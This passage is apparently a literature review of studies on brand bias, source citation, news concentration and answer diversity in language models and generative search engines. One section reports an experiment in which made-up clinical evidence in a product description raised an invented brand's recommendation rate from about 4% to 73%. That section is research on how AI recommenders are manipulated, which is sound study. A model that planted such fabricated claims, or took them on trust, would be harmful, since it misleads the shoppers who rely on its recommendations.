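In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found a far stronger preference for known names when nothing else distinguished the products. They listed ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price, customer rating and number of reviews. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas random choice would have picked it 10% of the time. Anker cables and Duracell batteries were also recommended every time over invented rivals. Because every rival was invented, these trials cannot show whether a less famous real brand would have done as well.

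The real brands' lead disappeared quickly when the products differed. In trials with one real and one invented brand, the invented brand won about 97% of the time if its product was clearly better. Chu and Hou then tested smaller advantages. They estimate, by interpolating between no advantage and the smallest one they tested, that the invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews.

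The average across the three models hides how much Claude differed from the other two. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Its share with Claude never rose much above 42%, however large the rating advantage, so the known brand kept its lead. A single threshold therefore cannot describe AI recommendations in general.

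A known name won every trial in Chu and Hou's experiment but gained less than half a position in the experiment by Monaco and colleagues, probably because of how much other information the models had. Monaco and colleagues used full product pages that differed in many ways, while Chu and Hou removed every difference except the name, so the name acted as a tiebreaker. That effect could still matter a lot for goods that really are almost identical, such as batteries.

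An ordinary search step can also remove the known brand before the model chooses. In a small test, Chu and Hou used software to select, from ten products, the five whose descriptions best matched the question. The known brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. When the models received all ten products, they recommended the known brand every time. Commercial search systems are much more elaborate, so the test shows only that the selection step can matter more than the model's preferences.

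### Rewriting pages for AI

Companies have responded with generative engine optimisation, which means writing or changing web pages so that AI systems will pick them. *GEO* (2023), the paper that introduced the term, reported that such changes could make a source up to 40% more visible in AI answers. Adding citations, quotations and statistics helped most. An industry now advises companies to add features such as FAQs and summary boxes.

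Chen and Koudas found no sign that these popular features work. When they compared pages on the same website, those with a list of frequently asked questions got 3% fewer AI citations than those without, a difference that could be chance. Pages with such a list did get 18% more citations overall, but these lists are more common on websites that AI systems cite often anyway. More relevant pages also got more citations. If a page's best paragraph matched users' questions one standard deviation more closely, the page got about 16% more.

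Monaco and colleagues tested rewriting directly by having GPT-5.5 make the target pages better organised, smoother or more authoritative. A different model checked that the rewriting had not added or removed any facts. The rewritten pages gained an average of 0.02 positions, which could be chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.05. The page's true names improved its position about 20 times as much as the rewriting did.

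These results do not really contradict the 40% in *GEO*, because adding statistics and quotations gives a model new information, whereas Monaco and colleagues changed only the style. *GEO* also measured visibility in an answer, while Monaco and colleagues measured rank among five products. *What Gets Cited* (2026) describes a stricter way to test individual changes, with 252,000 trials on six models. Each trial presents two sources that differ in one respect, with brand names removed and the order swapped. This isolates the effect of the content, but without brand names it cannot show whether better content makes up for an unknown name.

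False information can also help an invented brand. In one experiment, Chu and Hou kept the products identical but added made-up scientific evidence, such as a clinical trial, to the invented brand's description. The models had no way to check this evidence, and it raised the invented brand's win rate against the real one from about 4% to 73%. Sales pressure such as "limited stock" raised it only to about 12%. The fake evidence had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in the brand's rating.

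The advantage shrank when other brands copied the tactic. Chu and Hou again used lists with one real brand and nine invented ones. They varied how many of the invented brands made such claims, while the real brand never made any.

| Invented brands with claims | Real brand's share of recommendations | Average share per brand with claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
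| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

When every rival makes the same claim, it no longer distinguishes any of them, so familiarity again decides which brand gets recommended. Invented brands that made no claims got no recommendations once a competitor made one.

Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison is loose, because the invented brands started with no recommendations and so ended up worse off only if optimising took money or effort. The real brand recovered nearly all of its lead without changing its text.

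### Whether the models amplify popularity

A model would mention popular brands more often than lesser-known ones even if it only matched the attention people already give them. Monaco and colleagues did not compare the models with ordinary search results or market shares, so their audit alone cannot show that the models favour popular brands more than people already do.

Their figures suggest that mentions may be less concentrated than Google searches for the brands. The most popular fifth of brands got 1.4 to 2.8 times the average number of mentions, or roughly 28% to 56% of the total. Google searches for brand names are probably far more skewed. If the most popular fifth had 90% of those searches, for example, the models would be spreading attention more widely than the searches do, even though they still favour popular brands.

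*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that language models tended to mention larger companies more often. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, put 250 questions about five industries to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and recorded how often the answers named each of 50 brands, ten per industry. The rank correlation between mentions and company size, mostly measured by revenue, was 0.64 in February 2026 and 0.62 when Żatuchin repeated the test in September.

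But mentions were less concentrated than company size in all five industries. In business software, the Gini coefficient was 0.19 for mentions and 0.81 for size. The models named HubSpot more often than Salesforce, even though Salesforce had 85% of the ten companies' combined revenue and more than ten times HubSpot's.

Part of the difference arises because the models often give lists. One company can take almost all of an industry's revenue, but an answer that names five companies counts equally for each. If every answer named the same five of the ten firms, the Gini would be only 0.5. Consulting answers named about five of the ten on average, so their Gini could not have been much higher than the 0.45 for revenue, though it was well below that, at 0.23. Software answers named only about two of the ten, so lists explain much less of the gap for software.

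The mix of questions probably matters more. The ten software companies include makers of sales software, online whiteboards and search-marketing tools, which mostly don't compete with each other. A model could name the same market leader every time for each kind of software and still produce fairly even totals. This may be happening here, since at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers for 204 of the 250 questions. Revenue within each kind of software would be a better baseline. Żatuchin's results count against amplification across whole industries, but it could still happen within a narrower market.

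Popular brands may also have an advantage because their products are better, but none of these audits measured quality independently. Monaco and colleagues suggest comparing recommendations with an independent list of offers matched for price and specification, which would show whether the models leave out equally good products from smaller companies.

Older recommenders are another possible baseline, and language models may compare well with them. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, gave models lists of films that people had watched and asked for ten more. They measured popularity bias as

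$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{a \in R}\log\phi(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{a \in U}\log\phi(a)$$

where $R$ is the set of recommended films, $U$ is the set the person had watched and $\phi(a)$ is the number of ratings that film $a$ has. A score of 0 means that the recommendations are about as popular as the person's usual choices. GPT-4 scored 0.39, which means that its recommendations typically had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the films the person had watched. Two standard collaborative filters scored 0.63 and 0.96, or about 1.9 and 2.6 times. Of the four language models, only GPT-3.5 scored higher than the better filter, at 0.68. Chu and Hou's summary of earlier research wrongly reports the opposite result.

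These models are now several generations old, and the filters were simple. The language models were also much less accurate, with lists of ten that included a film the researchers had held back from the person's history at most 8% of the time, compared with 41% for the better filter. Lichtenberg and colleagues point out that the filters could learn from everyone's ratings, whereas the language models had only one person's history. Low popularity bias is also easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. Films chosen at random had a popularity bias score of −4.0, but almost never matched what people had watched.

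## Which sources generative search cites

Language models favour well-known brands, but the websites that generative search engines cite are, on average, less popular than those in ordinary search results. Many of these engines also cite fewer sources per answer, and people rarely click on those sources. The evidence on concentration can seem contradictory because some researchers count the sources in a single answer, while others add up the sources in thousands of answers.

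### From question to click

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser while it answers. These data usually include the search queries, the pages the search found and the pages ChatGPT cited. The researchers asked up to 80 questions in English and Chinese, and repeated most of them 20 times. The averages per answer were:

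| ChatGPT version | Search queries | Main pages found | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking found nearly four times as many pages as GPT-5.3 Instant but cited only about two more, so it left most of the extra pages uncited. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 answered fewer of the questions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that, as the platforms changed over time, the number of search results varied substantially but the number of citations stayed fairly stable.

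When a model answers from memory, no source has a chance of being cited. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, all from models that could search the web. The logs recorded no search for 34% of the answers from Google's models and 24% of those from OpenAI's.

How researchers access a model can also affect how often it searches. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, found that GPT-5.4 mini searched in only half of the requests made through the API, the connection that developers use. It cited 21 websites in English, whereas the public ChatGPT product cited 641. Google's API model and AI Overviews cited almost the same number, 457 and 468. An audit that uses the API can therefore make ChatGPT's citations look much more concentrated than they are for ordinary users.

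If the model does search, its queries determine which pages it can find. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English for about two-thirds of their answers to Chinese questions, which made Chinese-language pages unlikely to appear in the results. GPT-5.4 Thinking often searched in several rounds, and it restricted 25% of its first-round queries and 55% of its later queries to a single website. Pages on other websites can't appear in the results of those queries, however relevant they are.

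A model's search results matter far more to which pages it cites than the page features that publishers control. Chen and Koudas found that every page ChatGPT's model cited had appeared in its own search results. Those results explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website, while features such as length, headings and how well the text matched users' questions explained only 2.8%. The model's results also rarely overlapped with those from Google or Bing for the same queries, so a high rank in ordinary search does not guarantee that a page will appear in them.

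Established pages may still keep some of their advantage in generative search. Chen and Koudas found that Gemini cited a page 34% more when the number of other websites linking to it was one standard deviation higher, while ChatGPT's model cited it only 4% more. The link counts, from the search-marketing data company DataForSEO, dated from after the citations, so some of the links could have resulted from the attention a page got by being cited.

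It is harder to tell which pages a model reads than which it cites. Perplexity's Sonar typically logged ten relevant pages per answer and cited five, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs left out pages that the model read but didn't cite. Jiang and colleagues found that about 17% of the extracts ChatGPT's search returned from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with under 2% from uncited pages. A long extract may give the model enough evidence to support a sentence, though length could also reflect the type of website.

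A citation doesn't show how much a page contributed to the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore distinguishes being cited from influencing the text. A small website could supply most of an answer while a famous one gets an equally prominent link for confirming a date.

Google users rarely click on the sources cited in AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of users, who clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

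### Less popular websites, and often fewer of them

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the first page of Google's ordinary results with the sources in AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 11,500 queries run in December 2025. The 1,000 most popular websites, as ranked by the Tranco list, supplied 37.8% of the ordinary results, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of those in Gemini. The gaps were wider for the result or source listed first, where the shares were 52.7%, 40.0% and 32.6% respectively.

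*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* also found that generative engines draw on websites well beyond the first page of Google. On average, 53% of the websites in an AI Overview were not among the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were not among the top 100.

But an engine can cite both obscure and very popular websites more often than ordinary search does, so a lower average popularity can hide a preference for popular ones. In the same comparison, GPT-4o with an optional search tool drew 81% of its sites from the million most popular, the smallest share of any engine. Yet among its citations to those sites, the median website ranked 1,124th, compared with 2,352nd for ordinary Google results.

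Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 55,936 queries on six AI search engines, Google and Bing. The AI engines averaged 4.3 links to 3.4 websites, while Google and Bing averaged 10.3 links to 7.3. All six AI engines nevertheless spread their links more evenly across websites than either Google or Bing, as measured by the Gini coefficient, and 37% of the websites appeared only in the AI engines' answers.

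The comparison may overstate the AI engines' diversity in two ways. Six engines will usually find more websites between them than two, even if each has a narrow range. An engine that cites very little also gives most of its websites only one or two citations, so its citations look fairly evenly spread. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the low Gini coefficients of Gemini and Grok.

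Grossman and colleagues found an average of 9.2 sources in AI Overviews and 9.7 in Gemini, compared with 8.8 in ordinary results. Their averages are higher than those of Zhang and colleagues, probably because they analysed only queries for which all three gave sources. The data from Zhang and colleagues included answers without links, which made up 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's.

Less popular websites are also not necessarily small or independent. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than ordinary Google results listed them. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) compared AI Overviews with the top five ordinary results for medical questions. The AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often, and academic health systems and government health services less often. The top five results appeared in the AI Overview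 only 44% of the time.

### A few big websites and a very long tail

The Gini coefficient of 0.68 in *Synthetic Sources?* reflects a few frequently cited websites and many rarely cited ones. The four engines cited 7,675 websites. The top 25 received 23.8% of the citations, and 59% of the websites were cited only once. Wikipedia came first, with about 3.6% of all citations, and government websites received a third of the citations that went to the top 25.

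An engine can have a higher Gini coefficient, meaning its citations are spread less equally, because it cites more small outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that OpenAI's models gave 67.3% of their news citations to their 20 most-cited outlets, while Google's gave 31.9%. Perplexity's models gave their top 20 an even smaller share but had a higher Gini than Google's. They cited 1,430 outlets, many of them only once or twice, compared with 881 for Google's models and 707 for OpenAI's.

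Generative search cites some AI-written pages, mostly from less-cited websites. *Synthetic Sources?* ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 19,154 cited pages and classified about 16% as AI-generated. Only 3% of the pages classified as AI-generated were on the 25 most-cited websites. The true share of AI-generated pages may be higher than 16%, because Pangram missed about 31% of articles in a test on sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. It did not misclassify any human-written texts in a test of 200.

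| Engine | Gini across cited websites | AI-generated share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 9.4% |
| Copilot | 0.49 | 27.8% |

Copilot spread its citations most evenly and cited the largest share of AI-generated pages, while ChatGPT spread its citations least evenly and cited the smallest share. Four engines are too few to establish a general trade-off, but the table shows why a more even spread isn't automatically better for readers, since it can come from automated pages as well as from good small publishers.

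### How each answer can narrow while the pool widens

Suppose 100 people each ask a different question. Ordinary search shows each person ten websites: seven popular ones that are the same for everyone and three specialist ones that differ for each question. A generative engine cites four specialist websites per answer, also different for each question. Each person now sees four websites instead of ten, but the number of different websites across all the questions rises from 307 to 400. Each popular website's share of the links falls from 10% to zero.

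This is the reverse of the case where a recommender gives each reader more variety but leads everyone to the same items. Specialist publishers as a group gain from the change, but a reader who wants to compare several accounts has fewer links to choose from. How much that reader loses depends on how many of the ten results they would have opened.

Repeating a search turns up still more sources. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 retrieved an average of 132 different pages over 20 runs of the same question, but only about 23 main pages in a single run. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different sources, and neither sees the full range.

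### News

Some of the clearest evidence of concentration comes from news. Tobitt reports that in IPPR's test, the leading source on each tool was on average four times as prominent as the next. The leading brand's average share of 34% would alone add 1,156 (34²) to the HHI, almost two-thirds of the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. ChatGPT used the Telegraph in 4% of its answers, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

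Nielsen found the tools far more concentrated than British news use in 2017. He calculated each tool's HHI from its ten most-cited brands. He also mentions a French study with an HHI of around 2,000.

The difference in method he pointed out could greatly affect the British comparison. Tracking data counts a story once for each person who reads it, while IPPR's test counts each of its 100 invented queries once, regardless of how many people, if any, would ask it. The two methods could therefore give different results even if people used AI tools and news websites in the same way.

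*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) made a much broader comparison, between five AI systems' citations of news sites and visits to those sites. The citation counts came from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing data, and the visit estimates came from Similarweb, another data company. Citations were more concentrated than visits for all five systems. In the median country, the concentration of citations, measured by HHI, was 1.23 times that of visits for Grok, 1.35 times for ChatGPT, 1.57 times for AI Overviews and 2.08 times for Gemini.

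Carragher acknowledges that some of this gap may be unavoidable, because AI systems cite only a few sources per answer. The Ahrefs questions are also in English and weighted towards the United States, which probably favours the few outlets in other countries that publish in English. Carragher found similar ratios, from 1.60 to 1.76, in a second dataset of real users' questions, about 40% of which were not in English. That dataset covered at most 31 countries per system, so the estimates are very uncertain.

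The concentration only partly reflected existing audiences. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. The AI systems' rankings of outlets correlated more strongly with each other (0.65) than with the ranking by visits (0.51). This suggests that the systems have common biases that readers do not share, and it fits the British case, in which ChatGPT relied on the Guardian and left out the BBC.

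In some countries, the incumbents that generative search favours are state-controlled outlets. When people asked questions in their own country's language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with a similar share of visits. Russia and China account for most of this difference.

Carragher also estimates that the HHI of news ownership in the United States would rise by 33% if all of Google's ordinary search traffic passed through AI Overviews and visits followed their citations. That is about 3.4 times the effect of the merger between Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. But few people currently click on the citations, so the estimate is better read as a measure of how differently AI Overviews distribute their links than as a forecast.

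### Blocking and licensing

Large publishers cause part of the shift away from popular websites by opting out of Gemini. Websites can stop Google from using their content in Gemini through a setting called Google-Extended. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that appeared in both ordinary results and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries but never among Gemini's sources. All 21, including the New York Times, CNN, the BBC and Reuters, had blocked Google-Extended.

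AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite websites that use the blocking setting, although Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for a website's popularity and subject, and they did not establish its cause. Both generative engines were less likely to cite popular websites even after the researchers accounted for blocking, so blocking can't explain the whole shift.

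Licensing deals could have the opposite effect, and IPPR suggests them as one reason for the Guardian's prominence in ChatGPT. The evidence for this is weaker. Google's Gemini used the Guardian in 53% of its answers, nearly as often as ChatGPT's 58%, and a deal with OpenAI cannot explain Gemini's citations. To separate the effect of a deal from an outlet's other advantages, researchers would need to compare its citations before and after signing with those of similar outlets that had no deal. IPPR's test cannot show this because it covers only one point in time.

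The BBC's case shows that blocking works differently from tool to tool. The BBC did not appear in ChatGPT or Gemini, but AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of news queries. Perplexity used it for 36%, even though the BBC blocks the crawlers Perplexity uses to collect web pages.

### Prominent voices on social media

A generative engine could cite less popular websites and still favour the best-known people on each one. In *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026) tested whether engines favour well-known creators on X, using 44 organisations that build blockchain-based services. Each organisation has a public leaderboard of the creators who promote it on X. The researchers asked Grok and Perplexity three questions about each organisation and checked which of its top 100 creators the engines cited.

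Creators near the top of the leaderboard were cited much more. The average top-ten creator's share of citations exceeded that of the average creator in the bottom half by 4.3 percentage points with Grok and 4.8 points with Perplexity. When Grok could use only posts on X, the gap grew to 7.2 points.

Popularity may not be the reason, because the leaderboard also rewards quality and consistency, and creators near the top may write more posts that answer the questions. Alipour and colleagues also report that creators with more followers had higher-ranked exposure. However, that analysis includes only creators the engines cited, and the rank appears to be their place on the leaderboard, so it does not show how much a larger following raises the chance of a citation. The organisations are also unusual because they reward creators for promoting them.

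### Different engines, different days

Which sources gain also depends on the engine. Researchers often measure the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources the lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across the two. Two lists of nine sources with three in common have a similarity of 3/15 = 0.2. Grossman and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, and only 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes both.

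Ordinary search engines also return different results from each other. On a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google and Bing scored 0.14 for a sample of 100 queries. Google's results were closer to those of AI Overviews (0.23) and Gemini (0.21) across the main set of queries. Unlike Google's and Bing's results, Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews now appear on the same page.

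Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, found even less agreement, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.008 between the sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. Tannenbaum works for Aiso Boost, a company that monitors AI citations, and used only 15 questions, all about software for tracking visibility in AI search. Many companies publish pages on that subject, so low overlap is less surprising than it would be for a factual question.

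The sources also change when the question and the engine stay the same. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice at the same time, the similarity between the two sets of sources was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* repeated its queries after about two months and found an overlap of 45% for ordinary results and 18% for AI Overviews.

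Much of this turnover is between pages on the same websites. Jiang and colleagues found that two runs of the same question on GPT-5.5 had a similarity of 0.29 for pages and 0.40 for websites. A publisher's position is therefore more stable than any one article's. Websites that came up in more of the other runs were also more likely to be cited, and this link was stronger for websites than for individual pages.

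Chen and Koudas followed citations for 90 days and measured how much of the citation pattern within each website persisted. For ChatGPT's model, adjacent two-week periods shared 40% of the variation, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. The figures were 47% and 29% for Gemini, and 22% and zero for Perplexity.

A page's past citations for a question predicted new ones far better than how closely its text matched the question. Chen and Koudas attribute this to the page's rank in the engine's own search for that question, rather than to cumulative advantage, where being cited leads to more citations. A page that ranks well one week will probably rank well the next, whether or not the engine cites it in between.

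An update to an engine can change every publisher's chance of being cited. The average number of pages ChatGPT found fell from 39 with GPT-5.2 to 19 with GPT-5.3, although the questions were not all the same. A publisher can therefore lose citations without changing its website, and an audit of one version may not apply to the next.

### Fewer visits from search

Most of the effect on publishers so far probably comes through ordinary search pages that now include AI Overviews. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* reports that 24% of people use AI to look for information every week. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, weekly use for news doubled in a year but reached only 6%. The Columbia Journalism Review cites data from the measurement companies Comscore and Similarweb showing that ChatGPT and Perplexity supplied a negligible share of visits to news sites.

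How often people see an AI Overview depends on what they search for. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found AI Overviews for 13.7% of its queries, but for 64.7% of those written as questions. Grossman and colleagues found them for 51.5% of a different sample of real users' queries. At least half of the pages cited by the AI Overviews in the first study carried display advertising, so their owners lose income when readers stop at the summary.

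*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* uses panel data to link AI Overviews to fewer clicks and to more people ending their browsing session. The link remained after the researchers controlled for differences between users and for the kinds of query that tend to produce an AI Overview. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results and increased the number of searches that ended without a click.

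Publishers told researchers they expect visits from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, according to IPPR. That figure is a forecast by companies seeking payment from AI firms, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

AI search summaries do not harm every website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* contrasts its results for Wikipedia with earlier evidence that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit. AI Overviews often cite both sites, so frequent citation does not guarantee more visitors.

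A general fall in search traffic could favour incumbents even if AI answers cite a wide range of websites. Nielsen and Fletcher found that direct visits to news sites are more concentrated than visits through search. Suppose a large outlet gets 80 direct visits and 20 from search, while a small one gets 10 and 20. The large outlet has 77% of all visits. If AI summaries halve the visits from search, each outlet loses 10 visits, but the large outlet's share rises to 82% (90 of 110). The effect would be weaker if the remaining search clicks went mainly to small outlets.

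## How wide a range of answers language models give

A chatbot can cite many websites and still tell everyone much the same thing. Researchers therefore study epistemic diversity, the range of distinct claims or valid answers a system gives. Newer models make a wider range of claims than older ones, but a narrower range than ordinary web pages contain. When a question has many good answers, these models tend to repeat a few standard ones.

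The loss of variety is easiest to see across many answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) gives the example of a group of students who each ask a chatbot to write about a famous physicist and all get essays on Einstein. Every essay may be accurate, but the group learns about only one physicist.

### Counting claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of claims in 1.7 million answers from 27 systems. They gave each system 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, most of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. A language model then split the answers into about 70 million separate claims. Software grouped two claims if each implied the other, so "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one.

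The researchers then calculated the effective number of groups. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$,

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four equally common claims give $D = 4$. If one of the four makes up 70% of a model's claims and the others 10% each, $D$ falls to 2.6, meaning the model's answers are about as varied as if it made 2.6 claims equally often.

Wright and colleagues estimated how much of each model's range of claims they had sampled, then cut the samples down until all were equally complete. Samples of equal size would have understated the range of the more varied models, because more of their rare claims would have been missing.

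Epistemic diversity rose over time in three of the four model families tested, all except Alibaba's Qwen. The largest gains were in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The newest systems tested date from 2025, so the test does not show whether the rise has continued.

Every system still scored below a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for the name of each topic. The web pages averaged 3,110 effective claims, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic, so the result concerns what is available to people as a group. One long answer could easily contain more claims than the single page a person would otherwise have opened.

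Giving the models web search results raised the effective number of claims, averaged across models, from about 940 with parametric memory alone to about 1,600. Smaller models produced more diverse claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suspect this is because large models memorise more. Another possible reason is that the measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a small model that makes more mistakes could get a higher score.

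### Whose knowledge the answers contain

Search results increased diversity most for general topics and for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, and the gain was larger for countries on which those searches found more varied pages (a correlation of 0.73).

They also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more in five countries and the local-language articles significantly more in none. A claim that appears only in, say, the Japanese article about a Japanese politician is therefore less likely to reach someone who asks a chatbot.

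The requests were all in English, though, and people who ask in their own language may get different claims. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this, as it found that sampling answers across several languages covered a broader range of cultural knowledge.

### Einstein, Hawking and Euclid

Counting claims cannot show which good answers are missing, so Kirsten and colleagues chose questions for which they could list many valid answers in advance. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to name or write about a well-known person in one of six professions. Ten answers to the same request contained only 1.9 to 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. All 100 of Llama 4's short articles about a physicist were about Stephen Hawking.

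Together, the models named 70 physicists, while Wikipedia's list has 1,077. Their coverage of Wikipedia's lists ranged from 2% of the 4,983 composers to 24% of the women philosophers. These percentages make the models look narrower than they are, because the request was for well-known people and the lists include many obscure ones. Still, some omissions are hard to explain by obscurity, since no model ever named the film composers Hans Zimmer or John Williams.

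The researchers found the same pattern in mathematics. When they asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians have published at least 200. Euclid's proof is correct and short, so it is a sensible default, but a student who sees only that one misses techniques that would be useful for other problems.

The models could produce many more names than they gave by default. Asking once in each of ten separate conversations produced an average of 2.9 different valid names, while asking ten times in one conversation, each time for a different person, produced 8.2. This had limits, especially for small models. After 100 rounds in which the researchers excluded every earlier name, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid, and it had quoted Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

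### How decoding favours likely text

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding rule picks one. A rule that always picks the most likely token produces the same text every time. Chatbots usually pick at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour likely tokens. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$.

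Raising the temperature seems an obvious way to get more varied answers. Suppose a model gives one valid answer a probability of 90%, nine other valid answers 1% each, and 1,000 nonsensical answers 0.001% each:

| | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely valid answer | 99.9% | 90% | 19% |
| Nine other valid answers together | 0.1% | 9% | 18% |
| Nonsensical answers together | 0% | 1% | 63% |

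Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doubles the share of less common valid answers, but it also makes most of the output nonsense. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this shape in the probabilities of 14 models. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

Developers can also set the decoding rule to ignore all tokens below some cutoff, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues found valid and invalid tokens mixed together far down the ranking. A cutoff strict enough to exclude the invalid tokens therefore also removes valid ones. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better. The losses compound as the text gets longer. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid options at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the valid answers remain possible.

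Decoding is therefore only part of the cause. It can make lopsided probabilities more lopsided but cannot easily balance them, so researchers have also studied how training produces them.

### Raters who prefer typical text

Preference tuning is one likely reason that models give a narrow range of answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human raters favor familiar-sounding text even when it is no better, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read.

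The argument compares a tuned model with its base model, the version that has only been through pretraining. Because a base model learns to predict ordinary text, the probability it gives an answer is a rough measure of how typical that answer is. Zhang and colleagues assume that raters reward an answer for its quality plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of that probability. If tuning works perfectly, the new probability of answer $y$ is then

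$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma} \times e^{\text{quality}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model close to its base version. If raters have any typicality bias, $\gamma$ is greater than 1. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With $\gamma = 5$, the tuned model tells the first 88% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the urn model with an exponent above 1, where a small lead in past choices becomes a larger lead in the probability of being chosen next.

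To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero. But if typical answers are also clearer or better organised, some of what looks like bias is a reasonable preference.

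### Where training loses variety

Preference tuning is not always the stage at which most variety disappears. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced it through the training of Olmo 3, whose developers published the model at every stage. They compared answers to the same request by meaning, across 15 kinds of task. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

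| Version | Fine-tuning on example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

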